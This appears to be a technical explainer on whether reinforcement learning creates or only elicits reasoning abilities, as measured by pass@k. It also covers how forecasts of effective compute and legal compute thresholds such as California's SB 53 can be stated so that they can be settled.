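A small experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) illustrates the argument that RL brings out abilities a model already has. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got 29 school mathematics problems wrong when it gave its single most likely answer, and got them right after RL. The base model also solved each of the 29 at least once when it made 64 attempts per problem.

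### ProRL and longer training

ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL for much longer than usual. It penalised drift from a reference copy of the model, and periodically replaced that copy, to stop the model's answers from becoming too uniform. ProRL reported that the trained model solved problems the base model couldn't solve even with many attempts.

Wu and colleagues retested the released models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the researchers had worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious motive to find against it. The team also corrected a bias in ProRL's favour, which arose because the automatic checker often rejected the base model's correct answers for their format. These are some of their results for the first version of ProRL, with the base model's score before the slash.

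| Task | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts | Most attempts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% / 18% | 32% / 100% | 48% / 100% | 100% / 100% (8,192) |
| Colouring 20-node graphs | 0% / 88% | 25% / 100% | 41% / 100% | 90% / 100% (4,096) |
| Boxnet, a planning task | 2% / 10% | 19% / 29% | 25% / 37% | 35% / 49% (16,384) |
| Family relationships | 14% / 84% | 90% / 86% | 100% / 88% | 100% / 88% (1,024) |

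On the dice task, RL looks like it clearly created an ability when models are compared at 128 attempts, but at 8,192 attempts it looks like it clearly brought out an ability the base model already had. On Boxnet, ProRL stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts tested. On family relationships, the base model was already ahead at 128 attempts.

ProRL extended what the model could do in places, but gains like the one on Boxnet were exceptions. On a broader collection of 3,404 questions, a second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved, only 9 of them in mathematics. It failed on 175 that the base model did solve.

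Calling ProRL's starting model a "base" model is also misleading, because it had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through RL. Even if ProRL only brought out abilities its starting model already had, those abilities would be due partly to DeepSeek's RL, not only to the prediction of human text. A pass@k comparison can show that an ability existed before a particular stage, but not which objective produced it.

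### How solid are the crossings?

Chen Yang re-examined nine released RL models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. On a shared set of 1,000 problems, only one model showed a statistically supported crossing, meaning a clear lead at small $k$ and a clear deficit at large $k$. After correction for testing nine models, no model showed a statistically supported crossing.

A short limit on answer length is part of the problem because it makes the base model look less able than it is. Unfinished answers count as wrong, and with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, ProRL's base model left 30.6% of its answers unfinished, compared with 2.0% for ProRL. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, ProRL did fall behind its base model on 1,060 new competition problems, at some point between 12 and 63 attempts per problem. There was no good evidence of a loss in two larger models.

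The losses come from a few problems rather than a general narrowing of ability. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved the first 105 times and the second never. Across the models studied, about 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve collapsed like the second, usually because the RL-trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. Most other hard problems became easier.

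Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) addressed the question without using large $k$. It compared 20 RL-trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, and split each gain in single-attempt score into three parts. Finishing is the gain from completing answers within the token limit. Reliability is the gain from getting finished answers right more often. Reach is the RL-trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the RL-trained model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong.

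Reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model seemed to solve, just five held up when Yang drew more samples or checked the solutions. For the second version of ProRL, finishing explained the whole physics gain at its training limit of 8,000 tokens. However, all 20 models were trained from models that could already reason at length, so the study provides little evidence about RL on a plain base model. Most of the training also included little or no physics.

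### When researchers know what pretraining contained

With commercial models, nobody outside the company can check whether a "new" solution was in the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this by pretraining a small model on their synthetic arithmetic problems, using those with 2 to 10 operations. They then ran RL on problems at four difficulty levels. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

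On problems within the pretraining range, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as the elicitation camp would predict. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by as much as 42%, depending on the training tasks. The most effective tasks had 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than the base model had seen. Training on them also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

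That last result suggests how RL can get past the limit of its own samples. Practice on problems the model sometimes solves can raise its success rate on harder ones until it solves some of those too and can learn from them. The elicitation argument is right about the first step of RL, but it may not hold after many steps.

The chess study of pretraining and RL found both effects in one experiment. For all but the smallest model, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL, and sometimes fell slightly, while pass@1 kept rising. To find out why, Shen and colleagues sampled 128 lines of reasoning per position and compared the probability of each legal move before and after RL. They singled out three kinds of change:

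- **Amplification:** the correct move was already among the model's three favourites and became more likely.
- **Tail discovery:** the correct move had a probability below 5% and rose into the top three.
- **Wrong-mode amplification:** the correct move stayed outside the top three, and the model grew more confident in its favourite wrong move.

On easy puzzles, RL's main effect was amplification. On hard puzzles, RL more often raised the probability of correct moves that had been unlikely (tail discovery), but it also more often reinforced mistakes (wrong-mode amplification). These two effects can largely cancel when pass@16 is averaged over many puzzles.

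If a base model gives the correct move in a puzzle a probability of 4%, it has about an even chance of finding that move at least once in 16 attempts. But a puzzle often needs several correct moves in a row. If three moves each have a 4% chance, the model completes the solution once in about 15,600 attempts. If RL raises each to 80%, the model succeeds in about half its attempts. The base model could already find each move, though it almost never found the whole solution, so whether RL created an ability depends on whether we mean the ability to find a move or to solve the puzzle.

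Shan Yang studied a sample of physics problems on which RL had made a language model more reliable, and found that every step judged decisive also appeared somewhere in the model's answers from before RL. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whose score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with RL. Artificially exaggerating the base model's existing preferences brought no consistent gain on these problems, which suggests that RL did more than strengthen those preferences.

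A mixture in which the RL model generated about 4% of the tokens and the base model generated the rest recovered 90.5% of the gain. Starting each of the base model's answers with "Alright" recovered 35%, which looks much more like elicitation than new knowledge. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model solved 61.4%, so at least some of RL's weakness at large $k$ comes from less varied answers rather than a lack of ability.

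### What imitation and RL each carry over to new tasks

An ability that transfers to new tasks is more useful than one that works only on the training tasks, and pass@k on familiar tests doesn't measure transfer. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* trained a model with 11 billion parameters under one set of rules and tested it under another. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used left and right.

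| Task under new rules, text version | Before further training | After more imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, games solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, steps correct | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Imitation severely hurt performance on navigation, probably because the model kept giving compass directions when asked for left or right. RL's gain in the card game was only 3.5 points, so "generalizes" overstates that result. The RL runs also began with a round of imitation, which the model needed to produce answers in a usable format.

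Later work suggests that the data matter as much as the objective. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the generalization gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples, and notes that imitating a strong model's reasoning can match or beat RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), fine-tuning lowered a model's general abilities by 4 to 8 points, while RL left them almost unchanged. RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, whereas RL after fine-tuning only made the model more consistent. An apparent limit of RL may therefore sometimes result from the imitation stage before it.

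Imitation tends to score higher than RL on ordinary tests when models get many attempts. Wu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics dataset by each method. On Minerva, RL scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but imitation scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.1%). Chen Yang found the same pattern with a smaller model and 3,000 new problems. Four RL runs fell below the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed below it up to 4,096, while the imitation run stayed above it throughout.

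A little imitation may be enough to let RL improve results at large $k$ too, by introducing abilities that RL then makes reliable. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve. They fine-tuned the model on these, ran RL, and repeated the process with harder problems for three rounds. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

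### What a large k gives credit for

Pass@k counts a right answer however the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed blindly would solve 23% of the problems in 256 attempts, 64% in 1,024, and nearly all of them in 8,192. Wu and colleagues found that, with 8,192 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, ProRL's base model solved 93.3% of the problems and ProRL solved 83.3%. The difference is three problems out of 30, and blind guessing would do better than either model with that many attempts.

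Multiple-choice tests are worse for this comparison because a model can guess the answer. Cheng and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B's base model reached 100% on GPQA Diamond at the largest number of attempts they tested, while a version trained by RL on mathematics reached 97.5%. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 99% of the questions right at least once in 16 attempts. The base model's lead shows only that its answers varied more.

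Guessing doesn't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. On AIME 2024, they found one for five of the six hard problems they could judge. Base models also caught up in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess is very unlikely. These checks support the finding at hundreds or perhaps a couple of thousand attempts, but not at 8,192. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) rightly treats pass@k as one imperfect measure of what a base model can do.

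For most practical purposes, a model that solves a task once in a million attempts can't do the task, even if the solution is genuine. If M writes $10^4$ tokens per attempt, each attempt takes $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, so finding one solution takes about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Finding 255 of them would take as much compute as M's RL stage. The user would also need a way to recognise the right answer among a million attempts.

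The choice of $k$ can shift nearly all the credit from one objective to another. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and RL changes M's chance of solving each on a single attempt. The chance rises from 60% to 90% on 50 problems, from 2% to 50% on 30, and from one in a million to 10% on ten. On the other ten, it falls from 1% to zero. The last column gives RL's compute-equivalent gain if the reference curve rises 10 points per tenfold increase in compute at every $k$.

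| Attempts | Before RL | After RL | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.7 | 61.0 | About 1,100 |
| 16 | 59.8 | 88.1 | About 690 |
| 256 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 96.3 | 90.0 | 0.2 |

With one attempt per problem, RL seems equivalent to a thousandfold increase in pretraining. With 256 attempts it seems to add almost nothing, and with a million it seems to have done harm. The near-tie at 256 also hides a large change in which problems M can solve. It gained ten that had been practically out of reach and lost ten that it could sometimes solve before. Counting gained and lost problems separately, as Wu and colleagues do, shows this change.

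The number of attempts, $k$, should therefore match how people will use the model. Someone who asks a question once and can't check the answer should use $k=1$, where RL's measured contribution is large. A developer who has an automatic checker and can run 100 attempts should use $k=100$. Much larger values are useful for studying which abilities RL could build on, since a long RL run can find and reinforce a success that the base model produces once in a thousand attempts.

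## How should a forecast about effective compute be worded so that it can be settled?

A forecaster has to choose the number of attempts, the yardstick and the attribution rule in advance, while someone who measures M after the fact can choose whichever suit their purpose. If the forecaster doesn't specify them, two people who bet on whether "RL will contribute more than half" can look at the same data and both claim to have won. The best-known forecasts that use effective compute don't specify several of these choices.

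### What three forecasts mean by effective compute

Tom Davidson, the lead author of the 2023 estimates of post-training gains, also wrote a report on AI takeoff for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. Takeoff here is the period in which AI goes from performing a fifth of cognitive work to performing all of it. The report splits effective compute into three factors:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software}\times\text{FLOP per dollar}\times\text{dollars spent}$$

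Software is the efficiency factor, set to 1 for 2020 methods. Davidson's median guess is that AI able to do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a professional would take $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2020 methods. AI able to do 20% of them would take about 10,000 times less, though Davidson considered any factor from 10 to 100 million plausible. In the simulations, the median time to cross that gap is about three years.

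Nobody can run the reference recipe, because it is whatever experts in 2020 would have built with that much compute and two to five years to experiment with it. The measure is the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, that AI could "readily" perform. A task counts if organisations would profit from using AI for it and could arrange to do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson concedes that this share would be hard to measure. World output provides a rough check, since AI that had automated 1% of cognitive tasks should be adding about $0.5 trillion a year to it.

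Davidson's model has no separate term for RL. It counts RL's operations as physical compute and any further gain as software. RL added 8.5% to M's operations and multiplied M's effective compute by 32, so nearly all of the gain would appear as software progress. Davidson's model also leaves out data and training environments, which RL depends on heavily.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also multiplies training compute by software efficiency. Its reference recipe is the methods of whichever year has an efficiency of 1, and it measures capability by METR's time horizon. The project estimates that effective compute grew about 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-5 used less than ten times GPT-4's physical compute, so more than a thousandfold must have come from better methods. That figure combines the gains from RL with those from better data, better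 pretraining and longer reasoning. The project also forecasts time horizons beyond METR's longest tasks, so someone would have to build an extended set of tasks before anyone could settle a forecast about, say, month-long tasks.

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt instead compares AI with people in the same profession. Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute moves AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations and also allows three times as many copies to run 1.25 times as fast. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. That would add about 7 standard deviations, a level at which there is no human to compare the AI with.

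Greenblatt's evidence comes from pretraining and RL. For pretraining, he compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute and scored about one standard deviation higher on exams such as the LSAT. For RL, he uses the steps from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3, treating each as roughly a tenfold increase in compute. Each step improved performance in competitive programming and mathematics by about one standard deviation.

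But those increases were in RL compute, whereas Greenblatt, like Epoch AI, defines effective compute by scaling up existing methods. At Ord's rough exchange rate, ten times the RL compute is worth only 2.2 times the pretraining compute. One standard deviation per 2.2-fold increase is about three per tenfold increase. The same test results therefore support an estimate of 1 or 3 standard deviations per tenfold increase, depending on whether RL operations are counted one for one or converted to their pretraining equivalent. Greenblatt calls the error bars huge, and gets 2 to 6 from human brain sizes and 2 to 4 from AlphaGo Zero.

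| Forecast | Reference recipe | Yardstick | Where RL's gain goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | What experts could have built from 2020 ideas | Share of cognitive tasks, by 2020 value | Software |
| AI Futures Project | Methods of a base year | Time horizon, on tasks partly still to be built | Software efficiency |
| Redwood Research | Existing methods, scaled up | Standard deviations among professionals | Compute, in the comparison of o1 with o3 |

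If effective compute grows a millionfold in a year, AI would cross a 10,000-fold gap in eight months, provided both figures use the same unit. But Davidson measures the gap in units of 2020 methods, while Greenblatt measures growth relative to the methods in use when AI research becomes automated. If newer methods gain more from scale than older ones, a tenfold increase in one unit isn't a tenfold increase in the other.

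### Did RL contribute more than half?

Here is how that question comes out for M under six wordings.

| RL's share of... | Share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| The operations in training | 8% | No |
| The machine time in training | 15% | No |
| The index score, by Shapley value | 9% | No |
| The index score, with RL counted last | 20% | No |
| Effective compute in FLOP, with RL counted last | 97% | Yes |
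| The improvement over an earlier release on the same base model | 100% | Yes |

In the last row, M's developer had already released the version that scored 60 after imitation, so RL accounts for all 15 points of the improvement. This reading of the question is natural for anyone who follows product releases, and it gives the opposite answer to most of the other rows.

A share is also a fraction of a total, and a capability index has no meaningful total. On the 0–100 index, the 15 points RL added are 20% of M's score. On the other index in this example, RL raised M from 126 to 140, and those 14 points are 10% of its score. That index has no natural zero, so its makers could add 100 to every score, which would reduce RL's share to 6% without any change in M.

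A compute-equivalent gain avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between two scores. It is therefore better to ask about a factor than a share when a factor will do. For example, "Will RL multiply effective compute by at least 10?" is easier to settle than "Will RL contribute more than half?"

### What the wording has to fix

M's figures show how much depends on each choice.

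| What to state | What happens to M if it stays open |
|---|---|
| Reference recipe and its date | The gain has no fixed unit, and a recipe trained on recycled RL solutions makes RL look weaker |
| Yardstick | The gain is 32 on one benchmark and 2.5 on another |
| Inference budget | The gain is 2.5, 10 or 32 |
| What counts as RL | Filtering M's rollouts and imitating the good ones could count as RL or as imitation |
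| Reused and teacher compute | Total training compute is $6.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP, or $1.25\times10^{25}$ with the teacher's training |
| Attribution rule | RL gets 7 points or 15 |
| Data source | Only the developer knows the score before RL |
| Gains beyond the reference curve | The gain is "above 1.7" or 32 |

### A sample question

The following question fixes all eight. It uses open models because anyone can test them.

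> Of the eligible models released in 2027, did the one with the highest final score have a compute-equivalent gain of at least 10 from its reinforcement learning?

1. A model is eligible if its developer released the final weights between 1 January and 31 December 2027, and has also released the checkpoint from just before RL began. That checkpoint's score must lie between the fitted scores of the smallest and largest reference models.
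2. The reference recipe is the one behind Alibaba's seven general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models of September 2024, which have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For this question, each counts as trained on 18 trillion tokens at $6N$ FLOP per token, which gives a range of about $5\times10^{22}$ to $8\times10^{24}$ FLOP.
3. The yardstick is the plain average of the percentages correct on GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro, in the versions available on 1 January 2027.
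4. Every model may generate up to 16,000 tokens per question. Testers sample answers until the budget runs out and submit the most common one. They test each model with and without four worked examples in the prompt, and keep the better score.
5. RL means any stage that scores or ranks whole answers, including preference training and rejection sampling. Training in which a teacher grades each token counts as imitation. If imitation follows the first RL stage, its effect counts with RL's, because no checkpoint separates them.
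6. Text from teachers or from earlier RL runs counts as part of the starting checkpoint. The question covers only what this model's own RL added, and the compute behind that text doesn't enter the calculation.
7. RL gets credit for the whole change between the starting checkpoint and the final model.
8. Testers fit $\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = a + k\log_{10}C$ to the reference models by least squares, where $s$ is the score as a fraction. They read the effective compute of both versions off this curve and divide the later figure by the earlier one. The curve may extend to ten times the compute of the largest reference model. A score beyond that point counts as the end of the curve, and the result is then a lower bound.
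9. Anyone may submit a result by publishing the code and all the answers by 31 March 2028. The median of the submitted gains decides, whatever its margin of error. If there is no eligible model or no result, the question is void.

The threshold of 10 matches the tenfold extension in rule 8. A model that starts at the top of the reference range and goes past the end of the extended curve still has a gain of at least 10, so the question always has an answer, which might not be true with a threshold of 100.

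If the reference curve has a steepness $k$ of 0.417, which matches the earlier slope of 10 points at a score of 60, the answer for M depends on the number of tokens per question. With 10,000 tokens, M scored 65 before RL and 75 after, so the gain is about 14 and the answer is yes. With 500 tokens, it scored 60 before and 64 after, so the gain is 2.6 and the answer is no.

The question has two weaknesses. All three benchmarks are public, so their test items may have leaked into training data. By 2027, the starting checkpoints of the best open models may also score above every Qwen2.5 model, which would leave only smaller models eligible. A newer reference family would fix the second weakness, but its training text would probably contain more output from RL-trained models.

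### What outsiders can observe

Companies that keep their weights private rarely release a checkpoint from before RL or say how they divided their compute, so outsiders can mostly observe only the finished model. Even a public score can leave a forecast in dispute. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A question about whether the model exceeds 155 needs to state that the central estimate decides the answer. It should also name the version of the index, since Epoch AI revises its method.

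Forecasts of physical compute can be precise and still miss what people care about. Each earlier GPT release had used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed $10^{27}$ FLOP to continue the trend. A bet on that figure would have lost by a wide margin, even though GPT-5 was much more capable than GPT-4.5.

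In a rare disclosure on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP in training, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that McCandlish thought outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* attributes the same figure to Kaplan, whose essay on loss appeared that day.

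*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a follow-up in which McCandlish says the figure covers RL as well as pretraining. That makes it more useful than most disclosures, but it is only an upper limit, and it applies to "most" models without naming them. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. RL's share also can't be worked out from the limit, since a model trained with $9\times10^{25}$ FLOP could have used 5% or 60% of it for RL.

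Nesov's reply also shows why a question about physical compute should say whether operations at different precisions count equally. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with $3\times10^{26}$ operations on 8-bit numbers. Older chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips 4.4 times as fast, so two runs that take the same machine time can differ several-fold in their operation counts.

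Forecasts about effective compute would be easier to settle if companies disclosed more about how they use their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to report this regularly and an independent auditor to check the reports. Their example includes categories such as serving customers (19%) and research on capabilities (64%). If the reports listed pretraining, RL and generating training data separately, they would be enough to settle questions about RL's share of operations, but not about how much of a model's ability comes from RL.

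### Legal thresholds in physical compute

McCandlish's figure, $10^{26}$, is also the threshold in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a "frontier model" is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations. A developer with such a model and annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and must issue a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the operation count includes later fine-tuning and modifications, so RL on top of a base model adds to the total.

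New York and Illinois use the same threshold, and the European Union's AI Act uses $10^{25}$, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The article says only a handful of models now exceed $10^{26}$, and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Such projections count models by physical compute, which may be a poor guide to how many have the abilities that worried legislators.

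M used $6.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP, which is below both thresholds, although its effective compute of $1.9\times10^{26}$ exceeds both. If its teacher's training counted, M would cross the European threshold but not the American one. Epoch AI points out that when a model is distilled, rules typically count only the student's training. The AI Act does count the compute used to generate synthetic data, but a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating that data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Compute for reward models is also not counted.

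A fixed threshold in physical compute also becomes more permissive as methods improve. Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a model that needed $10^{26}$ FLOP in January 2026 would need only $10^{25}$ a year later. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers drop to $10^{25}$ FLOP. That change would offset one year of progress at Ho's rate, or about two years if the compute needed fell threefold each year.

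McCandlish expects the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a limit on pretraining loss, which would account for more efficient pretraining but not for RL.

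If effective compute were written into law, a regulator would have to maintain a reference recipe and could measure a model only after its developer had trained it. Epoch AI notes that physical compute is roughly known before training begins, can be audited afterwards and is comparable between companies. Those are good reasons to keep physical compute as a first filter for choosing which models to test. The threshold has to be low, though, because the filter fails if several leading models fall below it.

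California can revise its compute threshold. The legislature's findings in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), are that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The law also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, according to the Governor of California (2025). In November 2026 an expert panel convened by the governor recommended independent testing, emergency shutdowns and a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors. The announcement, published in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), doesn't mention the compute threshold. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI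 development, and that legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.
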